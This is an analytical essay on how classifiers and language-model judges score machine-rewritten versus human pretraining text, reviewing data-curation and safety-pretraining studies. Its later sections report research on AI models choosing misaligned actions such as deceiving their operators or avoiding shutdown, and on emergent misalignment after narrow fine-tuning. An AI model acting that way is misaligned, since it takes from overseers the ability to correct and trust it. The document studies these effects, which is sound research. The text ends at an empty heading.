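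A smaller experiment avoids that problem. The team selected 10 billion tokens of good pages from RedPajama and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them twice over, reaching 45.5 per cent accuracy. A second model, trained once on the original pages and once on rewritten versions, reached 49.2 per cent. Both models learned from the same sources, so the rewriting made the difference, though the rewriter may have added some knowledge. Rewriting also helped ordinary pages, as a mixture of selected and unselected pages gave 45.6 per cent, and rewriting the unselected half raised this to 48.6 per cent.

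Niklaus and colleagues ran many more comparisons before they built FinePhrase. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged the results of 12 tests. In most runs, half the text was organic, taken from FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5. The other half was such pages rewritten by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model.

| Training text | Average score |
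|---|---|
| DCLM, organic | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages scored 4 or 5, organic | 11.82 |
| FineWeb pages scored 0 or 1, organic | 8.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half made of continuations of the pages | 13.73 |
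| Half rewritten in Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-style extracts | 11.81 |

Five of the eight kinds of machine text beat DCLM, the best organic corpus in the comparison. With a better rewriter, the table format reached 17.18 in the final FinePhrase data. A model trained on a mix of organic pages scored 4 or 5 and tutorials rewritten from pages the classifier had rejected, with scores of 0 or 1, reached 12.99, against 11.82 for the high-scoring pages alone.

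These gains are well supported. Across 72 runs with different random seeds, results varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, while the synthetic text added 4.7 to 5.2 points. Leaked test questions do not explain the gains, since the rewrites contained fewer of them than the original pages. The gains also held for larger models, up to 6.2 billion parameters. Rewriting can make organic text more useful for training, as *RePro*'s results also suggest.

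Rewriting DCLM pages as tutorials and mixing them with DCLM text gave 13.69, no better than DCLM alone. Mixing the same tutorials with high-scoring FineWeb pages gave 14.77. Part of the apparent benefit of rewriting may therefore come from combining different sources.

### Which rewrites help

The styles that scorers favour were not the most useful for training in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues. The three classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested favour Wikipedia style, and the FineWeb-Edu rubric favours textbook prose. In the training experiments, Wikipedia style was among the weaker formats, and textbook-style extracts added nothing to the organic pages. Continuations did better than both, although the model was prompted only to extend each page in its existing style, without tidying it.

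The Wikipedia rewrites still beat the high-scoring organic pages by 1.3 points, so they are not harmful. A maths problem with a clear solution might well earn a high educational score too. But the differences among formats are larger than the gain from polishing prose, and a scorer that rewards polish would not detect them.

Some of the gain also comes from how closely the training text resembles the tests. The table prompt asks for a table of the page's main facts, followed by a question about the table and its answer. SQuAD, one of the 12 tests, gives the model a passage and asks a question about it. Rewrites in table format raised the SQuAD result by 18.72 points over DCLM, which accounts for about 1.6 points of FinePhrase's 3.4-point average lead over DCLM in that format. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the general quality of training data with its fit to the format of the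 benchmarks.

DatologyAI tried to isolate the effect of form using only organic text. Conversational material, such as customer support exchanges and question forums, makes up 3.67 per cent of RedPajama. When the team raised its share to 50 per cent, accuracy rose from 43.2 to 44.1 per cent. This gain is small compared with the gains from rewriting, which suggests that matching the form of the tests explains only part of the benefit of rewriting. However, a forum thread resembles a test question much less than FinePhrase's tables do, so form could have a larger effect in FinePhrase.

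Models still needed organic text, above all for commonsense tasks. Training with the table format gave a score of 7.66 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.25 for DCLM, and the other teaching formats also fell behind on that test and on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. When Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewrites alone, the maths format scored almost as well as before, but the average for tutorials dropped from 14.30 to 12.32. The loss was mostly in commonsense tests, and adding organic text reversed it. The team attributes the loss to rewriters being unable to reproduce the variety of language on the web.

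BeyondWeb's mixtures, which were 60 per cent organic, raised the largest model's HellaSwag score from 65.7 to 69.1 per cent. So rewrites need not damage commonsense when enough organic text accompanies them. The danger is a filter that scores everything on one scale and lets high-scoring rewrites push out the blogs and stories that show a model how ordinary situations unfold.

### SYNTH against DCLM

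SYNTH, which language models wrote from Wikipedia articles, is a good test of whether scores predict training value, because it came first on both Propella-1's educational scores and the FineWeb-Edu classifier's. In Niklaus and colleagues' comparison of eight existing corpora, SYNTH reached 10.03, behind FineWeb's high-scoring pages at 11.82 and DCLM at 13.77. Only the pages that the classifier had scored 0 or 1 did worse.

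*It's All Training* reports the opposite, though its experiment has little in common with the other one. The Pleias team trained three models of about 600 million parameters that differed only in their training text. The model trained on SYNTH led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

| | Niklaus and colleagues | Pleias team |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.2 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
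| Training text | 21 billion tokens | About 158 billion tokens |
| Rivals | DCLM, filtered FineWeb, other synthetic corpora | English Wikipedia, educational PDF files |
| Training between pretraining and tests | None | Chat and exam questions, for the rivals only |
| Form of the tests | Three worked examples before each question | Mostly direct questions to a model that can follow instructions |

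The most important limitation is that Pleias did not compare SYNTH with DCLM or FineWeb in this experiment. Its Wikipedia corpus has only about 9 billion tokens, so the model trained on it read the same articles about 17 times, long after repetition stops helping much. Beating that model shows that SYNTH is better than heavily repeated Wikipedia text, but it is little evidence of how SYNTH compares with a large filtered web corpus.

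The tests also favoured SYNTH in the Pleias experiment, because a model trained on its questions and answers learns how to answer while it learns the facts. The two rival models had no earlier training in that format, and neither could give valid multiple-choice answers until the team trained it on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. Even then, both scored at chance on MMLU, with 24.0 and 25.6 per cent. The Pleias team concludes from the remaining lead that SYNTH's advantage is more than format. That is plausible, but 140,000 examples may be too few for a model of this size to learn to use its knowledge in the tests, while SYNTH's model practised the format throughout its training.

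The setup of Niklaus and colleagues has faults in the other direction, against SYNTH. They trained on 21 billion tokens, about a quarter of SYNTH. All their tests are in English, but a fifth of SYNTH is not. SYNTH's reasoning passages use special symbols, which the Pleias team added to its tokenizer as single tokens, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used the standard Llama 3.2 tokenizer, which would split many of them. Their main text also doesn't make clear whether SYNTH was the only training text or half of a mixture. If they trained on it alone, its low result partly repeats the finding that synthetic text needs to be mixed with organic text.

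A third result shows that SYNTH-trained models do well on the Wikipedia articles from which SYNTH was written and poorly on other subjects. The Pleias team questioned models on 500 of the articles' subjects and checked each claim against the article. The articles supported 41.7 per cent of the claims by SYNTH's 600-million-parameter model, compared with 31.6 per cent for Qwen3 0.6B, which had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. On 600 subjects outside SYNTH's sources, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent on subjects from its training data. The high educational score is therefore a fair guide for a developer who wants exactly the facts in those articles. It doesn't measure the breadth that a general model needs, and SYNTH did much worse than DCLM in the only comparison between them.

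Even so, the results from Niklaus and colleagues do not show that scores are useless. Training on FineWeb pages scored 4 or 5 beat training on pages scored 0 or 1 by three points, a large difference, so the classifier does separate poor pages from better ones. A classifier also selected the pages in DCLM, though it was not trained on a judge's grades. A scorer can reliably reject the worst pages without being good at identifying the best.

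### Template collapse

A comparison of rewriters gives more reason to doubt scores at the top of the scale. Niklaus and colleagues had six families of small models rewrite pages in the four teaching formats and averaged the results. SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model with 1.7 billion parameters, produced the best training text (16.55), and Qwen 3, at the same size, produced the worst (14.49).

The team then examined 1,000 outputs from each of these two models, which it had prompted to write a maths problem based on the page, with a step-by-step solution. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time and supplied a separate problem and solution. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 per cent of outputs. A judge that graded these outputs one by one would very probably score Qwen 3's higher, because a problem with its solution is more useful than a problem without one.

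However, Qwen 3's outputs were very similar to one another. Of its 1,000 outputs, 115 opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's outputs ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens and Qwen 3's from 100 to 2,600. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs per model, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse, in which the rewriter's output becomes so uniform that the model being trained learns less from each new example.

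Their evidence that uniformity caused the weaker result is suggestive at best. Across models, rigid formatting and training results had a correlation of −0.29, which leaves more than nine tenths of the variation unexplained. SmolLM2 also had the advantage that its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, and its lead came mainly from reading comprehension. Qwen 3 was only 0.2 to 0.4 points behind the Gemma, Llama and Granite models, so uniformity cannot have lowered its score much unless their output was nearly as uniform. The team also found that a complete solution in the right format could still contain faulty arithmetic or address a problem that did not suit the page.

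Even allowing for these doubts, a narrower finding still weakens the case for scores: the rewriter that followed its instructions best made worse training text than one that often failed to finish. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI found something similar when it had four models rewrite the same pages with the same prompt and compared the rewriters' own benchmark results. OLMo 2 7B scored lowest of the four, at 59.6 per cent, but its text trained the best model, which scored 49.9 per cent. Mistral 7B scored 66.0 per cent, and its text trained the weakest model, which scored 48.9 per cent. The one-point spread may be little more than noise, so the safe conclusion is that a rewriter's general ability did not predict how well its text trained models.

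### Better scores without better answers

Language-model judges and human experts can agree that a corpus has improved even when it is no more useful to a model. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, studied Flitto's pipeline for turning recordings of Korean medical and finance conferences into question-answer pairs. A language model first corrects each transcript using two other transcripts of the same audio. After the pipeline writes the pairs, a filter drops weak ones and rewords some of the rest. Shin and Kim ran the pipeline with and without each of these two steps, in every combination, to produce four corpora from the same 40 sessions.

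Four language-model judges and six experts in the two fields rated a sample of 200 pairs from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including accuracy and depth. Neither group was told which corpus a pair came from. To measure usefulness, Shin and Kim had six models of 2.4 to 9 billion parameters answer questions with help from each corpus. For every question, software retrieved the three closest pairs from the corpus and added them to the model's prompt. Two further judges scored the answers 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for wrong.

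| Corpus | Judges, 1–5 | Experts, 1–5 | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Corrected transcript only | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Filtered pairs only | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both stages | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

The judges and the experts both ranked the fully refined corpus first, and the experts saw a slightly larger improvement. By Laurito and colleagues' standard, which takes people's choices as the baseline, the judges show no bias here. Yet retrieval accuracy did not rise. Correcting the transcript raised the judges' ratings more than the other stage did, but it lowered accuracy by 0.061. The other stage, which barely changed their ratings, produced the best corpus for answering questions, though its gain of 0.018 could be chance.

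Before the experiment, Shin and Kim decided how large a gain would matter. The judges' scale spans four points and accuracy spans one, so an improvement of 0.18 on the judges' scale would correspond to 0.18 ÷ 4, or 0.045, in accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the fully refined and unrefined corpora was −0.020, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.040 to +0.001, which rules out a gain of 0.045. The test could also detect useful text. Models reached 0.231 without any corpus and fell to 0.100 with pairs from the wrong field.

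The loss from correcting the transcript is less certain, because it depends on which questions are included. A language model wrote most of the questions and reference answers from the corrected transcripts, so the answers share wording with the refined corpora and favour them. Shin and Kim therefore kept only the 115 of 163 questions whose reference answers leaned towards neither side. With all 163 questions, the loss shrinks from 0.061 to 0.007, and the fully refined corpus beats the unrefined one by 0.023. Their cutoff for how far an answer could lean is defensible, because they set it without looking at accuracy and the loss was significant at the five strictest of nine cutoffs. It is more certain that correction brought no worthwhile gain, since no cutoff produced an improvement as large as 0.045.

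The refinement may have changed how the corpus reads more than what it contains. The filter's instructions forbade adding facts, and it left about two thirds of the pairs unchanged. Shin and Kim also asked two frontier models every question without giving them any documents. In each of the four corpora, between 35.6 and 36.9 per cent of the pairs contained correct knowledge that neither model could supply.

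These results all measure retrieval rather than training. Shin and Kim argue that retrieval is the more generous test, because the model has the text in front of it and loses nothing to imperfect learning, so a corpus that fails there is unlikely to succeed in training. This is convincing for facts missing from the corpus, but much less so for presentation. A model can still find a fact in a clumsy sentence when answering a question, but in training it has to learn the fact from that sentence, and clearer or simply different wording may help. DatologyAI's rewrites of the same pages raised accuracy by 3.7 points through such changes in wording, which a retrieval test could easily have missed.

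Shin and Kim ran a small training check. They fine-tuned models from two families, training the finished models a little further, on each of the four corpora. The models then scored 1.6 points lower on multiple-choice tests than before, whichever corpus they had used. Scores for the refined and unrefined corpora differed by half a point, which was not significant. Such brief fine-tuning is a poor way to teach new facts, and they did not test pretraining. Also, language models wrote all four corpora, so the study compares more and less polished machine text and does not show how human pages would have fared.

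### Scoring a document without its neighbours

A scorer rates each document separately, but how much a model learns from a document depends on what else is in the corpus. The fiftieth account of the same battle adds almost nothing, yet a scorer gives it the same score as the first. Jiao and Xiong (2026) test this in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, using the rewriter from *RePro*, a project Xiong also worked on.

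They measure the training value of a group of documents by data influence, which *RePro* also tried as a reward. But they find it directly, by training a model on the group and measuring how much its error on a reference set falls. A method that scores documents one at a time has to estimate the group's value from those of the individual documents, usually by averaging them, and the average does not reflect whether the documents repeat or contradict one another.

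In their first experiment, Jiao and Xiong built groups of rewritten web pages with different contents but nearly the same average single-document value. Some groups came from a single topic cluster and others from as many as 20, and the groups' true values differed widely. The researchers then continued training a 400-million-parameter model on groups picked in three ways and averaged its accuracy on eight tests. With groups of 5,120 documents, average accuracy rose from 29.7 per cent to 30.9 when the groups were picked at random, 31.2 when picked by average single-document value and 32.0 when picked by true value.

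Almost all of true-value selection's lead over single-document selection comes from one test, SQuAD, where it scored 16.2 per cent against 10.3. With groups of 10,240 documents, the two methods tied on SQuAD, and their averages were 31.0 and 30.5. Single-document selection also had little basis for choosing between groups, because they all had almost the same average document score. The experiment shows that such scores can miss something important, but not how often they do so in an ordinary pool.

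The second experiment is closer to what developers do. Jiao and Xiong took pages from DCLM and had the *RePro* rewriter produce one, ten or fifty rewrites of each, always making a pool of 716,800 texts. The makers of Kimi K2 report at most ten rewrites for their own corpus, and fifty is a deliberate extreme. Five methods each picked 102,400 texts. Three of them score each document separately: the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a measure of word overlap, and a method that compares the directions in which the text and the reference set would push the model's parameters. The other two also consider how the chosen texts relate to one another.

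On multiple-choice tests the methods hardly differed. On tests where the model writes its own answer, the three single-document methods fell behind, and only the two methods that used relations between texts improved on the starting model. A developer who checks a filter with multiple-choice tests, as many do, might therefore miss this difference.

Repeated rewriting makes the narrowing worse. In a pool with fifty rewrites per page, the 716,800 texts come from only 14,336 pages. If a text's score depended mostly on its page, the best-scoring 102,400 texts would be rewrites of about 2,050 pages. With one rewrite per page, the same number of texts would cover 102,400 pages. Real scores vary among the rewrites of a page, so the narrowing would be less severe, but a classifier cannot prevent it. Synthetic text also gives a scorer fewer differences to use. Jiao and Xiong compared 1,000 rewritten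 texts with 1,000 organic ones and found that the rewrites differed less from one another, including in their individual training value.

At the extreme of fifty rewrites per page, even one of the methods that compare texts beat random selection only after Jiao and Xiong tripled the weight it gives to relations between texts, which raised its results by 4.7 per cent. Training value measured on a reference set can also mislead. The method that picked texts by their direction alone assembled groups of high measured value, but they were the least varied, and its models did worse at writing answers. Jiao and Xiong's reference set was a sample of 128 instruction tasks, which may not reward variety.

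Measuring the value of whole groups requires extra training for every group, so Jiao and Xiong looked for a cheap sign of where single-document scores go wrong. The sign is how far the documents disagree about the direction in which to push the model. For one small training step of size *η*, the error of the averaged estimate is at most

*β · η² · σ² ÷ 2*,

where *σ²* is the average squared distance between each document's push and the group's average push, and *β* limits how sharply the error on the reference set can curve. When they measured true value only for the fifth of groups with the most disagreement, they found 75 per cent of the best tenth of groups, against 20 per cent when they chose that fifth at random. Using a tenth of each group's documents to estimate the disagreement still found 69 per cent.

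If all the documents in a group are identical, *σ²* is zero and the averaged estimate is exact for that step. The formula can therefore reveal documents whose updates conflict, but not that a model has trained for hundreds of steps on near-copies of one page. Developers working with rewritten corpora need a direct measure of variety to detect that repetition.

Jiao and Xiong trained a small model in short runs of 200 to 400 steps, but DatologyAI saw a related effect when it trained models on hundreds of billions of tokens. Text in a single format, such as Cosmopedia's textbooks or plain questions and answers, gave an early gain that then levelled off. With BeyondWeb's more varied text, the lead over RedPajama kept growing, even in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

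## Scores for safety, values and depictions of AI

Developers also score text for attributes they hope will shape a model's character. They may want to exclude pages that encourage violence or add documents in which AI systems behave well. A preference for machine prose would be harder to justify here than in a quality score, because clear writing is relevant to FineWeb-Edu's rubric but not to a safety rubric. If rewriting a page changes only its wording but improves its safety score, all of the improvement is bias or noise.

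Tone is the most likely source of the bias. Chat models learn to answer politely, hedge and explain, especially on dangerous subjects. In their own output, this style usually accompanies harmless content. A chat model used as a judge may therefore treat the same style as a sign that a web page is safe, whatever the page recommends.

### An angry account and a calm summary

Suppose a woman blogs that her husband took her bank card the week after the wedding, and that for three years she had to ask "that bastard" for bus fare. She tells readers in the same position to ring a helpline from somebody else's phone, because he will be checking theirs. A model condenses the post to say that money can be a source of tension in some relationships, and that couples may find it helpful to discuss their concerns openly or consider professional support.

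| Feature | Blog post | Summary | Should it affect a safety score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the abuse | Condemns it | Presents it as a shared difficulty | Yes, in the post's favour |
| Advice | Call from a phone he can't check | Talk openly with him | Yes, in the post's favour |
| Swearing and anger | Present | Absent | No |
| First person | Yes | No | No |
| Hedges such as "may" | None | Several | No |
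| Detail about what he did | Specific | None | Only if it exposes someone or helps an abuser |

On a risk scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), the post might deserve a 1 and the summary a 2, since the summary's advice could put a reader in danger. A judge that responds to tone might give the post a 3 and the summary a 0. The preference gap is then −3, which favours the machine text because lower scores mean less risk. Merit is +1 because the summary is riskier, so the bias is −4. If the woman had urged readers to attack her husband, the post would deserve a higher score, but a calm paragraph with the same message would too. A developer who objects to swearing can score it separately.

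The summary omits most of the post, so this pair can only illustrate the mistake. A rewrite that changed only the tone should get the same risk score as the post.

No published study appears to have scored matched human and machine versions of the same pages for safety or values, so the tone explanation remains a hypothesis. Machine rewriting could even raise risk scores, because a rewrite that adds warnings mentions harm more often and the judge might react to those words. Any effect would be confined to sensitive subjects, because most web pages already score 0 for risk. SYNTH and FineWiki likewise scored near the safe end of Propella-1's scale.

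### Scoring the web for harm and rewriting it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published project to combine safety scores with rewriting. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the abstract calls GPT-4, graded pages for harm from 0 to 5 and gave a brief reason. The pages came from the FineWeb sample on which Hugging Face had trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Qwen2.5 7B, with the same prompt, and a small embedding model that the team had fine-tuned on graded examples then scored the corpus more cheaply. The team used the higher of the two scores because it wanted above all to miss as little harmful text as possible.

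The rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B, so judge, scorer and rewriter came from different families. It turned pages scored 1 to 3 into about 100 billion tokens of texts, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, that explain why the subject is sensitive. Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request, and Llama then turned the dialogues into educational articles on the ethics of the request. A page that the scorers wrongly flagged could therefore reach the model as assistant-style prose instead of in its author's words.

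The team's combined scorer gave too many harmless pages a score above 0, a problem the team had expected and accepted. The training data could make this worse for text like the invented blog post. To strengthen the embedding model, the team added 9,000 toxic examples to 30,000 ordinary web pages. Of these examples, 3,000 came from the forum 4chan and 3,000 from a collection of toxic online comments, so the model may have learned to associate rude, informal writing with harm. The other 3,000 came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated hate speech, which should have prevented the model from learning to treat machine-generated text as safe.

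Text length also affects the scores. When the team compared embedding models, it split long texts into chunks and used the highest score of any chunk. If each harmless chunk had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a ten-chunk page would be flagged 40 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a one-chunk page. A short summary of a long personal account would look safer just because it has fewer chunks.

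Maini and colleagues also tried Llama models as scorers but rejected them because they often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. One of these pages introduced a student's robotic sunglasses and opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 4 for suggesting self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. The playful tone seems to have misled the model, but the errors were not limited to informal pages. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a sober article on rainfall forecasts, citing financial advice and harmful activity. The team chose both examples to illustrate failures, and had required the models to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. The examples show that language-model scorers can badly misread harmless human-written pages, but not how often tone is the cause.

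A printed rewrite is based on a human-written caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of three Black victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a parent tells a child that people once did "very hurtful things to others" and mentions racism. The printed excerpt leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds trees that the caption does not mention. The caption neither praises nor excuses the killings. If the scorers marked it as risky, it was because of its subject, and a gentler text on the same subject would then look like an improvement.

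### Whether the safer-looking text made safer models

The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the corpus, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Such fine-tuning is harmless in itself but often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
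|---|---|
| Unfiltered by safety score | 38.8 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Pages scored 0 and rewrites | 33.6 |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same with moral education articles | 20.0 |

Training only on the pages that looked safest gave a less safe model than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. If so, a safety score is a poor guide to how much a page helps make a model safe, much as educational scores were a poor guide to training value among the better pages. The filtering barely affected general ability, with the model averaging 42.7 per cent on nine standard tests, against 42.8 for the one trained on unfiltered text.

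Adding machine-written text made the models considerably safer, but the experiment cannot show that the style of the text helped, because every addition was both machine-written and carried a message about harm. The refusal dialogues even had the same format as the test, a harmful request followed by an answer. To isolate the effect of style, the team would have needed a version with machine rewrites on neutral subjects, or one with human-written lessons about harm.

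### Documents about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave. They call an action misaligned if it serves the AI system's own goals against those of the people it works for, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. It based 2,671 of them on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the rest on a textbook. For each scenario based on an article or podcast, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI system makes the aligned choice and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. It generated none for the textbook scenarios. The documents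 included news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. According to the appendix, GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote them, and according to the main text, four open models did too. Either the aligned or the misaligned documents made up about 1 per cent of a model's training text.

The team trained another model on a corpus with most text about AI removed. They used a keyword list, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training text, and replaced the flagged pages with others. The list does not select pages by writing style, so this study tests the effect of depictions of AI and not the preferences of a scorer. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

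| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The aligned documents had a large effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover and persisted after chat training. When the team told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on aligned documents.

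The comparison between the two kinds of added document separates message from machine style fairly well. Both are machine-written and have the same formats, so style alone cannot explain a difference of 42 points. The comparison with the ordinary corpus does not separate them. Let *s* be the effect of adding machine-written documents about AI whatever they recommend, *a* the effect of the aligned message and *b* that of the misaligned one. For the article scenarios,

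*s + a = 9 − 45 = −36* and *s + b = 51 − 45 = +6*.

Subtracting one from the other gives *a − b* = −42, but *s* could have any value. If style had no effect (*s* = 0), the aligned message would be six times as powerful as the misaligned one. If the two messages had equal and opposite effects, each would account for 21 points and *s* would be −15, so machine-written documents about AI would have made the model choose better answers apart from any effect of their message.

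Some of the results fit such an effect. After chat training, the model trained with documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But when the team added those documents only late in pretraining, the finished models chose it about 42 per cent of the time. Tice and colleagues offer another explanation for the 21 per cent figure, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to correct. The imbalance between the two messages may also arise because the ordinary corpus already contains many stories of hostile AI, so a few more would add little. The main experiment did not include neutral machine-written documents about AI, which would give an estimate of *s*, or human-written documents about well-behaved AI, which would show whether the message needs machine-written prose at all.

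The team also tried other ways of depicting good AI, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than the main documents. This suggests that a pleasant portrayal is not enough. But unlike the main documents, the stories contain a lot of plot and do not resemble the test scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of prose style.

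The balance between human and machine text could shift most if a developer both removes human discussion of AI and adds these documents, because machine text then supplies most of what the model reads about how AI systems behave. Before chat training, this combination lowered the misaligned share from 9 to 4 per cent. After chat training, with the model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9 and 7 per cent, so keeping the human discussion reduced safety only slightly on this test.

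### Rating web pages as an assistant's replies

A judge's preference for assistant-like text can come directly from its rubric. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to this behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a question for each selected page to answer, and GPT-4o-mini used a rubric to rate the pairs from 1 to 5 by how well the text would serve as an AI assistant's reply. The team kept the 1,000 highest-rated pairs.

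The rubric, which comes from earlier work by Li and colleagues (2024), gives a 3 to an answer that is helpful and complete but "not written by an AI assistant", for instance because it includes personal experience. A 4 requires an assistant's perspective, and a 5 is for a "perfect answer from an AI assistant". The blog post about the bank card could not score above 3 under these rules, while its bland summary might get a 4. The rubric is a reasonable standard for selecting examples to teach a chat model how to reply, and Vetter and colleagues did not use it to filter a pretraining corpus. If a developer did, the rubric itself would exclude first-hand writing.

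An earlier step in the same study used a separate rubric, which treats personal accounts differently. The judge gives each text a quality score and a misalignment score, both from 0 to 10, and the rubric includes sample texts with the correct scores. A survivor's account of escaping an abusive relationship gets 9 for quality, the highest of the four samples, but it also gets 2 for misalignment, while a calm list of the warning signs of abuse gets 0. According to the rubric, a text that explicitly condemns harmful behaviour should score 0, and scores of 1 to 3 are for mildly problematic framing or passive acceptance. Even though the survivor plainly blames her abuser, the sample teaches the judge to treat her account as slightly more misaligned than the list. The team was looking for misaligned text, so this score did not count against the account, but a safety filter that kept only pages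 with a score of 0 would remove it.

These two samples differ in content, so, like the invented pair, they are not a matched test. They do show that people, as well as models, can write a preference for calm, impersonal text into a score for values.

The study's main experiment suggests why the choice between human and machine text could matter for a model's character. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the selected web pages, which GPT-4o-mini had tidied without changing their content or tone, and others on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same pages. After training on the tidied pages, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and 32 per cent of its answers in that run were incoherent. After training on the question-and-answer pairs, it gave misaligned answers up to 10.4 per cent of the time, with 9.6 per cent incoherent.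 Pairs written from random web pages led to misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time at the same training settings, so the subject of the pages mattered as well.

Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine phrasing made the difference. The tidied pages also came with questions, so the presence of that format alone cannot explain it. Part of the difference may come from how they counted misaligned answers. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored above 50 for coherence. Models fine-tuned on web pages tend to answer in the style of web pages, and if the judge marked that style as incoherent, some bad answers would have been left out of the count. At the lowest learning rate, which changes a model least, the two kinds of text gave Gemma 3 nearly the same result, 2.5 per cent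 for the tidied pages and 2.1 per cent for the new pairs.

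## How to measure the preference and reduce it

A developer can measure how far a scorer favours machine text by scoring several versions of the same human documents. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 0.30 to 0.43 points higher on average than the raw pages, but this difference combined the effects of cleaning, editing, genre and machine wording. Scoring a few intermediate versions as well can separate these effects. No published study appears to have done this in full, although earlier work has done parts of it.

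### The documents and their versions

The auditor starts with human documents from before chatbots came into wide use, for example from Common Crawl snapshots of 2021 or earlier. The date of a crawl is safer evidence of age than the date on a page, which its publisher can change. The sample should be random and include only pages that have passed the rule-based filters, since a scorer in production receives no others. However, the judge may have been trained on some of these old pages, and if familiarity raises their scores, the gap will look smaller than it is on new pages. To check for this, the auditor can record the probability the judge assigns to each version, as Awuni and colleagues recommend for comparisons between models.

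An editor and a rewriting model then produce the versions in the table. The editor works without help from a model, and both rewrites start from the cleaned page and keep to its length. The scores are invented.

| Version | What changes | Mean score | Rise over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | Nothing | 1.20 | |
| Clean-up | Menus, adverts and notices go, and every other word stays | 1.28 | 0.08 |
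| Human edit | An editor corrects grammar, order and unclear sentences | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| Machine rewrite, same register | A model rewords the page but leaves a blog post a blog post | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| Machine rewrite, encyclopedic | A model turns the page into an encyclopedia article | 1.60 | 0.16 |

Scoring only the original and the encyclopedic rewrite would give a gap of 0.40. Scoring the versions in between as well splits that gap into 0.08 from cleaning, 0.06 from human editing, 0.10 from machine origin and 0.16 from encyclopedic style.

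The model may have edited better than the person, so the 0.10 for machine origin is not necessarily bias. People who don't know who wrote which version therefore have to grade the human edit and the same-register rewrite under the scorer's rubric. If they prefer the rewrite by 0.04, the estimated bias is the remaining 0.06. Their grades need checking too. Awuni and colleagues had to drop one of their three annotators, who barely agreed with the other two and gave nearly the same confidence rating to every item.

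Only a machine writes in the encyclopedic style in this step. If the editor also rewrote some of the pages as encyclopedia articles, the auditor could tell whether the scorer rewards the genre regardless of who writes it.

### Checking that the facts survive

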